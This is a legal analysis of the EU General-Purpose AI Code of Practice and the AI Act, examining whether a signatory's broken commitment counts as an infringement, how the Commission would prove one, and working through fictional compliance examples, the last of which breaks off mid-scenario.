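# Legal consequences of breaching commitments in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

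## What does a company promise when it signs the Code?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop the AI models behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025 to accompany the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. A second regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, amended the Act in July 2026.

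The AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, whether or not the company has signed the Code. The Code gives those companies an agreed way to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory therefore has two texts to follow. An obligation is a duty that the Act imposes, and an infringement is a breach of an obligation. A commitment is one of the twelve undertakings in the Code, and whether breaking one is also an infringement depends on how closely it matches the Act's obligations.

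### Models, providers and systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are examples. The legal definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before bringing them to market. An AI system is the finished product built on a model, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot. The model usually comes from another company. Lawyers call the bank, or whoever builds the chatbot for it, a downstream provider.

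The provider of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This definition applies even if the model is free or the company is based outside the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Businesses that adapt another company's model become providers only in exceptional cases, according to guidance from the European Commission.

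Models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk carry extra duties. Systemic risks are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their possible effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since nobody can measure this directly, Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class when its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also put a model in the class by decision, and it can change the threshold as the technology changes. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the rule from the July 2026 consolidated text.

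The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises providers of these models. The Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

### The obligations in the Act

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models. In the version current since 27 July 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including how the company trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
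- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

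Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters along with information on its architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
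- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Such a provider must also notify the Commission that it has a model of this kind, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 55.

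Much of this language is open-ended. A company could interpret "adequate", "sufficiently detailed" or "without undue delay" in good faith, and the Commission could still disagree. EU product law usually addresses this problem with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the obligations it covers. Until a standard for general-purpose models exists, Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance". A provider that uses neither must satisfy the Commission by "alternative adequate means", which it has to explain and defend itself.

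### Chapters, commitments and measures

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting of the Code. Drafting began in July 2024 and included three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders and national governments. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the process involved over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The final text appeared about ten weeks after the 2 May 2025 deadline set by Article 56.

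The Code has twelve commitments in three chapters. The Transparency chapter has one commitment, to document the model and share the documentation. The Copyright chapter also has one, to write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and implement it. The other ten are in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A small company with a modest language model can therefore sign up to two commitments, while OpenAI or Google takes on all twelve.

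Under those ten commitments, the company first adopts a written framework for managing systemic risk. It then identifies and analyses the risks of the particular model, and uses criteria it set in advance to decide whether they are acceptable and whether to go ahead. It puts in place safety mitigations, as well as security mitigations against theft or unauthorised release. Before placing the model on the market, it sends the AI Office a report on these steps. The remaining commitments cover who inside the company is responsible for risk, how it reports serious incidents, and what records it keeps and publishes. The full wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

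None of the twelve commitments covers the public summary of training content, which has its own Commission template outside the Code. A company could therefore keep every promise in the Code and still infringe Article 53 by failing to publish the summary. The Code's list of objectives includes a more general warning that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

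Under each commitment stand one or more measures, which set out how to fulfil it. Commitment 8 shows the difference well. The commitment is to allocate responsibility for systemic risk within the company. Measure 8.1 requires the company to define and assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Under Measure 8.2 the people with those responsibilities must get enough staff, money, information and computing power, and under Measure 8.3 the company must promote a healthy risk culture. Even at this level there is room for argument. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) devotes a whole report to this one commitment and interprets it much as a court would interpret a statute, from its wording, its context and its purpose.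 (The Code is not perfectly tidy about its own vocabulary. The Copyright chapter describes its measures as setting out "commitments".)

The measures matter because many of them set a deadline or name a technique where the Act uses general terms. Article 53 requires a provider to inform downstream companies but sets no deadline. Measure 1.2 of the Transparency chapter requires signatories to provide the documentation, with any clarification the downstream company needs, within 14 days unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. On copyright, the Act refers to "state-of-the-art technologies" for recognising an opt-out. Measure 1.3 of the Copyright chapter specifically requires a signatory's web crawlers, the programs that gather pages for training, to obey robots.txt, the file that lists where on a website crawlers may not go. Article 55 requires incidents to be reported "without undue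 delay", and the Safety and Security chapter sets a limit of two days for those that affect critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) includes all three examples.

A signatory that sends its documentation on day 20, without a good excuse, has clearly broken its promise to send it within 14 days. It is much less certain that the company has also breached its duty under Article 53, which sets no such deadline.

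### The act of signing

To sign, a company fills in the Signatory Form and emails it to the AI Office. Under European Commission guidance, the person who signs should have enough authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive. The Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, but there is no deadline. A company that only plans to develop a model can also sign. After a company signs, the Commission adds its name to a public list if the company agrees.

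The Commission describes signing in stronger and weaker terms. Its guidance on the form refers to binding the provider to the Code. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) uses milder wording, saying that providers who sign "signal their intent to adhere". Elsewhere the Commission states that the Code "does not impose obligations". Read together, these statements describe a serious corporate undertaking to follow the Code as a route to compliance with the Act, not a second body of law that applies only to signatories.

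On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 (quoted in CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*). The Commission assessed the text of the Code and did not certify any company that signs it.

Signing simplifies a company's dealings with the Commission, which has said it will focus enforcement for signatories on monitoring whether they adhere to the Code. Other providers have to report the measures they have taken and explain why those measures are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company can sign only some chapters, but it loses the benefit of signing for the chapters it leaves out. It can withdraw its signature at any time. If the Code changes,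 the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version.

### Who has signed

The Commission first announced the signatories on 1 August 2025, when there were about 26 (Kroet, 2025, for Euronews). In September 2026, the official list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 names. Five are large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and ServiceNow. Six are well-known model developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other ten are WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

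xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show by alternative adequate means that it meets the Act's obligations on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. Meta did accept a different EU code in the summer of 2026 (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*), but that code covers the labelling of AI-generated content under Article 50 and does not affect Meta's position here. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent from the list of signatories. Not signing does not exempt any of these companies from Articles 53 and 55 if they place models on the EU market.

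The European Commission's list of signatories has shrunk since April 2026, when it had 28 names. Eight small firms, including Lawise, Cyber Institute and Humane Technology, no longer appear on it, and AI Studio Delta has joined. Some of the eight may still be signatories, because the Commission lists only those that agree to appear.

### When the rules apply

Publishing the Code did not change anyone's legal duties. Those duties began three weeks later, when the Act's chapter on general-purpose models started to apply. Article 101, which covers fines, started to apply a year after that, according to the timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Models already on the market when the duties began have a longer transition. How far either delay excuses a breach depends on the model and the kind of breach.

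| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code. |
| 2 August 2025 | The obligations in Articles 53 and 55 start to apply; new models must comply from this day. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the obligations, including with fines. |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 to comply. |

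## Is breaking a commitment itself an infringement of the AI Act?

A signatory that breaks a commitment infringes the AI Act only if the same conduct also breaches an obligation in the Act. The company that sends its documentation on day 20 infringes the Act only if 20 days is too slow under Article 53. The text supports this reading best, but no article states it outright, and the Commission has sometimes written as though breaking a commitment were much the same as breaking the law.

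### The four grounds for a fine

Article 101(1) sets out when the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and must have done one of four things:

- infringed "the relevant provisions of this Regulation";
- failed to comply with a request for information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
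- failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93, such as withdrawing the model from the market;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

Breaking a code of practice is not among the grounds for a fine listed in Article 101. This can hardly be an oversight, because a few lines later the same paragraph requires the Commission to take commitments made in codes of practice into account when setting the amount of a fine.

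Breaking a commitment does not in itself fall under the first ground. The phrase "relevant provisions of this Regulation" is broad, but a measure in the Code is not a provision of the Regulation. Independent experts wrote the Code, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council of the EU enacted it. The Commission would have to point to an article of the Act that requires signatories to keep their commitments, and there isn't one. The nearest candidate is Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary when it exercises its powers. A signatory that refused to deal with the AI Office at all might well breach that article, but so might a provider that never signed the Code.

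The other three grounds concern how a provider responds to the Commission's formal demands, and they can apply to a signatory at a later stage. If a company skips one of the Code's testing measures and then claims, in reply to a request under Article 91, to have carried it out, the Commission can fine it for the false answer, whether or not skipping the test was itself an infringement.

Under Article 93(3) of the AI Act, the Commission can issue a decision that makes a commitment legally binding if a provider offers it during an inquiry. No such decision makes the Code's commitments binding.

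### What the Act requires of signatories

Articles 53(1) and 55(1) set out what providers "shall" do. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) use permissive wording for codes of practice, which providers "may rely" on to demonstrate compliance.

Article 56, which governs codes of practice, places its duties on public bodies. The AI Office must encourage the drawing-up of codes and aim to ensure that participants regularly report to it on how they are carrying out their commitments. The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives, must monitor whether participants achieve a code's objectives. The AI Office "may invite" providers to help draw up a code and to adhere to it, but Article 56 has no rule on what a provider must do once it has accepted.

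Breaking a commitment may trigger one duty under the Act. The last sentence of Article 53(4), which Article 55(2) repeats for models with systemic risk, requires providers "who do not adhere to an approved code of practice" or follow a harmonised standard to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. In Article 56(7), "adhere" seems to mean joining a code, since the AI Office invites providers to do it. In Article 89(1), on monitoring, it seems to mean keeping to a code after joining. If the second meaning applies in Article 53(4), a signatory that drops a measure must, like a non-signatory, show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the obligation. A signatory that could not do so would infringe the Act because it had no adequate substitute, not merely because it had dropped the measure.

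The European Commission's description of the Code is consistent with the view that breaking a commitment is not in itself an infringement. Its questions and answers, last updated on 20 July 2026, present the Code as guidance for meeting existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe codes of practice as containing measures that providers "may implement" to comply with Articles 53 and 55. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, and a fine for a broken commitment alone would be hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

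### The case for the opposite reading

The Commission's reassurance that the Code neither creates nor extends obligations can be used to argue that breaking a commitment infringes the Act. On this argument, each commitment must restate something that the Act already requires.

This mistakes one way of complying for the only way. The same questions-and-answers page describes the Code as "a way" for providers to demonstrate compliance. Following a measure may be enough to meet an obligation without being necessary. Answering within 14 days presumably satisfies Article 53, but answering within 20 days might also satisfy it.

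Some commitments in the Code coincide with obligations in the AI Act. A signatory with no copyright policy breaches the Code's Copyright chapter and also infringes Article 53(1)(c) of the Act. The infringement arises from Article 53, so Meta, which has not signed the Code, would also commit it by having no copyright policy.

A better argument relies on Article 89(1), which allows the AI Office to monitor providers' compliance with the Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice". Read literally, "including" makes adherence part of compliance, so a provider that did not adhere to an approved code would to that extent fail to comply with the Act.

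However, Article 89(1) gives the AI Office a power to monitor and puts no duty on anyone else. A regulator may monitor conduct that is not itself an offence because doing so helps it find offences. The guidelines take this approach. They describe the task as checking whether providers comply with their obligations under the Act, and add that this monitoring "includes monitoring adherence to codes of practice". Article 89(2) gives downstream providers a right to complain about "an infringement of this Regulation", and they must identify the provisions of the Act concerned. It does not list breach of a code as a ground of complaint, although this would have been an obvious place to mention it if the legislators had regarded failure to adhere as a form of infringement.

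The literal reading would also put signatories at a disadvantage. If two companies each answered a downstream provider on day 20, and that was soon enough for Article 53 but too late for the Code, only the signatory would have infringed the Act. A company could avoid this liability by not signing. Legislators who told the AI Office to encourage codes are unlikely to have wanted that.

The Commission states that, for signatories, it will focus its enforcement on monitoring adherence to the Code. This describes where the Commission will look and does not mean that it will enforce the Code itself. The guidelines give a practical reason for this focus. Signatories are open about the measures they take, so the AI Office already knows what to look for, whereas it will typically need more detailed information from other providers. According to the guidelines, the Commission "will enforce with fines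 compliance with all obligations" from 2 August 2026. They mention commitments in connection with fines only as a possible mitigating factor.

The most awkward passage for the Commission is on its questions-and-answers page. There the Commission promises that if signatories had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would not, in the first year, treat them as having broken their commitments or "reproach them for violating the AI Act". Offering both assurances together suggests that breaking a commitment would normally lead to a reproach for violating the Act.

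The sentence mentions broken commitments and violations of the AI Act separately, which would be odd if they were the same thing. A company that was late with a commitment in August 2025 could easily have been late with the matching obligation too, so it made sense to reassure signatories about both. On its separate page about signing, the European Commission makes a similar promise about broken commitments without mentioning the AI Act. The sentence is still not well drafted, but it appears on an information page that also states that the Code imposes no obligations, and it cannot add a fifth ground for fines to Article 101.

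*The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025) assumes a closer link between commitments and fines, saying that signatories "may face additional financial penalties for substantive violations" of their commitments. The paper dates from March 2025, before the final Code, and makes the remark in passing while discussing companies that might strategically refuse to sign. The only support it offers is Article 101, which it elsewhere describes, more accurately, as a link between keeping to a code and a lower fine.

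### Does "approved" cover a code that is only assessed as adequate?

Articles 53(4), 55(2) and 89(1) refer to an "approved" code, but the Act does not define "approved". This matters because it is unclear whether the Code has ever been approved.

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) contained two procedures. In one, the AI Office and the Board assessed whether a code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and published their assessment. In the other, the Commission could "approve" a code by implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under the scrutiny of a committee of national representatives. Approval gave the code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Code has only an adequacy assessment, the Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Commission noted in that opinion that the Board would issue its own.

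If "approved" means approved by implementing act, the argument from Article 89(1) fails, because there is no approved code for the AI Office to monitor. The old wording of Article 56(6) favoured this reading, since it used the verb "approve" only in the sentence about implementing acts. The legal scholar Martin Ebers assumed the same reading in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), where he wrote that the Code would take effect only if the Commission approved it by implementing act.

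However, this reading would make signing the Code almost pointless. Providers that do not adhere to an approved code must demonstrate alternative means of compliance. If the Code was never approved, that requirement applies to every signatory, even one that has kept all its commitments.

The Commission chose the other interpretation in July 2025. Its guidelines refer to a code "assessed as adequate" wherever they explain the benefits of signing, and treat approval by implementing act as a further step that the Commission "may also" take. There was a precedent for separating these steps in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a supervisory authority approves a code of conduct and the Commission can then decide whether to give it general validity.

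The amendments of July 2026 come close to settling the matter. The European Union replaced Article 56(6) and removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The Commission now carries out the adequacy assessment itself, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Recital 41 of the amending regulation explains why. Codes of practice have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity", so there is no strict need for an implementing act to approve them. The recital adds that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. (It cites Article 54(2) for this, apparently a slip for Article 55(2).)

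The legislators did not update the other three articles, which still contain the word "approved". Because the old approval procedure is gone, the word can sensibly refer only to the adequacy assessment. Otherwise, the three passages would refer to nothing. A recital cannot override an article, but it can help to interpret an unclear one, and this recital supports the Commission's reading.

The AI Office may therefore monitor adherence to the Code under Article 89(1), so the argument from that article can't be dismissed merely because the Code lacks approval. The argument still fails for the other reasons, and Recital 41 adds another, since "limited legal effect" would be an odd description of a text whose breach could cost a company 3% of its worldwide turnover.

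Approval by implementing act, which would have given the Code "general validity", might have made breaking a commitment an infringement in itself, but the Act never defined that term. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares general validity to a mechanism in German labour law that lets the state extend a collective agreement to every employer in a sector. On that reading, approval would have made the Code an enforceable standard for all providers, including those that had refused to sign. The article also considers a narrower reading, modelled on the GDPR, in which general validity concerns only the territory where a code has effect, and finds both readings defensible.

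Ebers points out that, under Court of Justice case law, an implementing act may neither amend nor supplement the law it implements. The Commission could therefore have used one to clarify what Articles 53 and 55 already require, but not to add duties to them. A measure that went further than the Act would have been open to challenge, whether or not it had been approved.

Article 56(9) allows the Commission to adopt binding "common rules" by implementing act if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Under the guidelines, these rules would apply to all providers. Neither condition was met, as the Code was finished and passed its assessment. The provision still shows that the legislators kept binding rules in reserve in case a voluntary code failed.

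### Is the Code voluntary in practice?

Law firms generally describe the Code as voluntary and link fines to the Act. Jones Day (2025) refers to fines for infringing the Act's rules on general-purpose models and warns that following the Code does not eliminate regulatory risk. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) is less favourable to signing, stating that the Code gives no legal certainty and that its advantages "are not guaranteed". Mishcon de Reya calls the Code "voluntary and non-binding", but adds the qualifier "at this stage". Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* describes it as "no formal EU law but rather a co-regulatory instrument". Alexander Peukert, a professor at the university, was one of the Code's drafters.

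The Code does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, although a few sources say it does. King & Spalding wrote that signatories enjoy a "rebuttable presumption of conformity", meaning that the Commission would have to assume compliance until it proved otherwise. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also lists the Code as creating a presumption. Recital 41 has since expressly rejected this, and the Commission's guidelines had already reserved the presumption for harmonised standards. Even if the presumption existed, it would not make a breach of the Code unlawful. A signatory that broke the Code would lose the presumption, and the Commission would still have to find an infringement.

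The more serious doubts concern how much choice a company really has. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI guide 'leaves key questions unresolved'* reports that Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, partners at the Irish law firm William Fry, argued in July 2025 that the Commission was creating a "two-tier system", in which signatories would have a year's protection even if they fell short, while other providers would have none. According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, they also saw the copyright chapter as evidence that the Code had become a quasi-regulatory framework. An earlier draft called for reasonable efforts to avoid websites that infringe copyright, but the final text requires signatories to exclude them.

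The two-tier objection was somewhat overstated even then. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that it could not take enforcement action against anyone before 2 August 2026, because its powers had not started to apply. Non-signatories still face closer scrutiny, which may be reason enough for a company with a small legal team to sign. But that scrutiny has no bearing on whether a signatory commits an infringement when it breaks a commitment. Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature also suggest that companies can resist the pressure to sign, at least if they can afford lawyers.

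Ebers argues instead from the Code's legal status. The Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form "part of EU law", even though companies are free in theory to find their own technical solutions. He had "little doubt" that the Court would say the same of the Code, because it would shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the Act. His prediction partly rested on an implementing act and a presumption of conformity, and the Code now has neither. Even if he is right about the Court, it would not follow that breaching the Code infringes the Act, since a manufacturer that departs from a harmonised standard can still comply with the law by other means.

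He also complained that the third draft of the Code went beyond the Act, and called it a potential "Trojan horse". One of his examples was a measure requiring developers to check whether protected content obtained from third parties had been gathered by a crawler that obeyed robots.txt. The William Fry partners report that the final text dropped the requirement to verify the source of such data. Another was a duty to reduce the risk of copyright-infringing outputs and to prohibit infringing uses. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, this survived as Measure 1.4 of the Copyright chapter. A third was evaluation by outside experts before the release of a model with systemic risk, which he could not find in Article 55. The Commission evidently still expects external evaluators to play a part, since it says in its guidelines that it will take account of how undeveloped that profession is.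 Privacy World, a legal blog, also found elements in the Code that go beyond the Act.

A signatory accused of an infringement can argue in its defence that the Code measure it ignored goes beyond the Act, although critics usually present such measures as a reason to fear the Code. The further a measure goes beyond the Act, the harder it is for the Commission to find an obligation that the company breached by ignoring it.

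The strongest practical concern is that the Commission, which must interpret the open-ended terms in Articles 53 and 55, could come to treat the Code's measures as their ordinary meaning. It already suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the Code. The European Commission explains that it also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which was set up to promote consistent application of the Code. If the Commission adopted this interpretation and the Court of Justice agreed, failing to follow a measure could amount to an infringement after all. That would apply equally to companies that never signed the Code, because the duty would come from the Act.

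In *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, Kutterer and Karathanasis distinguish the choice to sign the Code from a signatory's choice to promise more than the Act requires. If the Commission enforced both kinds of promise alike, companies would have no reason to offer anything extra. The paper proposes a "firewall", an explicit statement by the Commission that extra commitments cannot trigger enforcement beyond the baseline obligations. It also suggests a safe harbour for companies that try in good faith to keep their commitments. The enforcement chapter of the Commission's guidelines contains neither a firewall nor a permanent safe harbour. A signatory that has promised more than the Act requires must therefore rely for protection on Article 101(1) itself, which does not list broken commitments as a ground for fines.

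## What does a broken commitment prove about compliance?

A broken commitment can help the Commission prove an infringement, even though it is not one in itself. How much it helps depends mainly on how closely the commitment follows the wording of the Act.

The Commission needs this help because many of the Act's obligations are open-ended. Article 55's phrase "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", for example, is too vague to design a security system from. The Code is more specific. Its security appendix, as published by the European Commission, lists many precautions, including multi-factor authentication, background checks on staff who could reach unreleased model parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), and encryption of those parameters "with at least 256-bit security".

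Suppose a signatory leaves its model's parameters unencrypted. Article 55 does not mention encryption, but the experts who drafted the Code regarded it as part of protecting a model, the Commission assessed the Code as adequate, and the company accepted the Code by signing. An official can cite these facts to argue that the protection was inadequate. The company can reply that it protected the parameters just as well by other means. In this case the reply would also work under the Code, because Measure 6.2 of the Safety and Security chapter lets signatories replace a listed precaution with another that achieves the same objective.

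If keeping a measure makes a company more likely to comply with the Act, breaking it must make compliance less likely, though perhaps only slightly. Breaking a commitment comes close to proving an infringement if the Act allows no other way to comply, but if there are many other ways, the breach shows only that the company did not use that one.

### Comparing the Code with the Act

A note above each commitment lists the parts of the Act the drafters based it on, so the two texts are easy to compare. Some commitments restate an obligation in the Act. Others, usually through their measures, add specific detail to an obligation that the Act states in general terms. A few arguably go further than the Act.

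| What the Act requires | What the Code requires | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55) | "keeping track of, documenting, and reporting" them "without undue delay" (Safety Commitment 9) | Restates the Act |
| Technical documentation with "at a minimum" the items in Annex XI (Article 53) | "at least all the information" in a standard form (Transparency Measure 1.1) | Largely restates the Act |
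| Reports "without undue delay" (Article 55) | A report within five days of learning of a model's part in a serious cybersecurity breach, or 10 days for a death (Safety Measure 9.3) | Gives concrete content |
| Model evaluation "reflecting the state of the art" (Article 55) | Evaluation by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as the company's own staff (Safety Appendix 3.5) | Gives concrete content, though critics disagree |
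| "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright" (Article 53) | "a point of contact" for rights holders and a way for them to complain (Copyright Measure 1.5) | Arguably goes further |
| Technical documentation for the AI Office "upon request" (Article 53) | A report on the model's risks "before placing a model on the market" (Safety Commitment 7) | Arguably goes further |

A signatory with no arrangements for reporting incidents breaks Commitment 9 and infringes Article 55, and the Commission hardly needs the Code to prove the infringement. The deadlines in Measure 9.3 are more useful as evidence. If a company reports a death on day 12, the Commission can cite the 10-day limit as an informed view of what "undue delay" means. It would still have to consider why the report was late, and the measure makes an exception for "exceptional circumstances".

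The report required by Commitment 7 is harder to tie to a legal obligation. The note above the commitment cites Article 55(1), which requires providers to assess and mitigate risks but does not require them to send the AI Office a report before release. It also cites Article 56(5), which is addressed to the AI Office, not providers. The European Commission's guidelines say the AI Office "expects proactive reporting" from providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they use a code. That is a regulator's expectation, and the Commission would need more than a missing report to show that a provider had failed to assess the risks.

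Whether a measure adds detail to a duty in the Act or goes beyond it is often debatable. The duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is so broad that the Commission can present almost anything in the Safety and Security chapter as a way of carrying it out. For example, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far. A company might argue that the Act never mentions such forecasts, while the Commission might call them basic planning. The copyright obligation is narrower, so measures that go beyond it are easier to identify.

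Some passages in the Code only recommend actions. For instance, signatories "are encouraged" to publish a summary of their copyright policy, so a company that keeps its summary private has not breached a commitment.

### Who bears the burden of proof?

The Act has no general rule on who must prove an infringement by a provider of a general-purpose model. The closest provision is Article 101(1), which in the amended text from Osborne Clarke allows a fine "when the Commission finds" that a provider intentionally or negligently did one of the things listed there. This wording suggests that the Commission must establish both the infringement and the fault.

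The procedure also suggests that the Commission must prove an infringement. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 adds rules on written observations and access to the Commission's file, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. EU competition law, under which the Commission has long fined companies, is more explicit about the burden of proof. Regulation 1/2003 requires the authority alleging an infringement to prove it, and a company claiming an exemption to prove that it qualifies.

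Articles 53(4) and 55(2) impose a duty to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". If that duty applies to a signatory that breaks a measure, the Commission could argue that the company must prove its own compliance, much as a company must prove that it qualifies for an exemption in competition law. The comparison is imperfect, because an alternative means is another way of obeying the Act and does not excuse an infringement.

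Article 52 of the Act also counts against this argument. A provider whose model passes the threshold for systemic risk can try to demonstrate that the model poses no such risk. If it fails, the Commission "shall reject" its arguments, and the model stays in the stricter class. Here the legislators put the burden of proof on the provider and specified what happens if it fails, but Articles 53 and 55 specify no such consequence. The Act also gives the Commission powers to request information and, when that information is not enough, to evaluate the model. The Commission would hardly need these powers if it could wait for the provider to prove its case.

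The most natural reading is that the provider must describe its alternative and produce evidence for it, after which the Commission must show that the alternative is inadequate. This is easier for the Commission if the signatory offers no explanation. If the signatory produces test results, internal policies and a reasoned comparison with the Act, the Commission must explain what is wrong with them. Only the Court of Justice can settle whether this reading is correct. A provider that followed a harmonised standard would be in a stronger position, because doing so creates a presumption of conformity and following the Code does not.

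Proving that a signatory broke the Code may be easy, because the Code requires signatories to keep evidence of whether they follow it. Under Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, they must keep records of their processes and key decisions "for the purpose of evidencing adherence". They must also review their risk-management framework at least once a year after releasing a model and record any failures to follow it, with the reasons. These records would not necessarily prove that a signatory broke the law, and under a recital in the same chapter, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

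Breaking a commitment may be better evidence of fault than of infringement. Once the Commission shows that a late incident report infringed Article 55, a signatory that had promised to report within five days will struggle to claim it didn't know speed mattered.

### Example 1: an incomplete Model Documentation Form

A fictional company signs the Transparency chapter and releases a language model in October 2026 without making the model's parameters public. It fills in most of the Model Documentation Form, the Code's template for recording how a company built a model and what the model can do. It leaves blank the entries for the energy used in training and how the company obtained its training data.

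Leaving fields blank in the Form does not automatically breach the Code. Measure 1.1 requires the company to have documented the information, but the company "may choose" whether to use the Form. If its engineers recorded the same facts in another up-to-date document, it has kept its commitment. This example assumes that they did not.

The relevant obligation is in Article 53(1)(a), which requires technical documentation to contain at least the information listed in Annex XI of the Act. The Form has no legal force of its own, so the Commission has to show that the missing facts are on that list. This is not difficult, because a footnote in the Form traces energy consumption to point 2(e) of the annex, and the annex also covers how the provider obtained its data. To impose a fine, the Commission would also have to prove intention or negligence, and a company that had the Form would struggle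 to explain the blanks.

Relying on alternative adequate means would help the company little here, because it can choose a different format but can't leave out content that the Act sets as a minimum. If it never measured its energy use, it can estimate the figure from the computing power it used. The Form allows "N/A" only when a hardware or computing supplier has not provided critical information, and the company should then disclose what kind of information it lacks. Leaving out the required content would probably infringe Article 53, and the Commission could establish this from the Act and the company's own documents.

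A company that reports using roughly 3,000 megawatt-hours for training falls short of the Code, because the Form calls for at least two significant figures. But Article 53(5) leaves detailed measurement methods to rules the Commission may adopt later, so a rounded but honest estimate probably satisfies the Act unless those rules require greater precision.

### Example 2: a skipped external evaluation

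A fictional developer signs all three chapters of the Code and, in November 2026, releases a model far more capable than its previous one. The developer's own staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, but nobody outside the company tests it.

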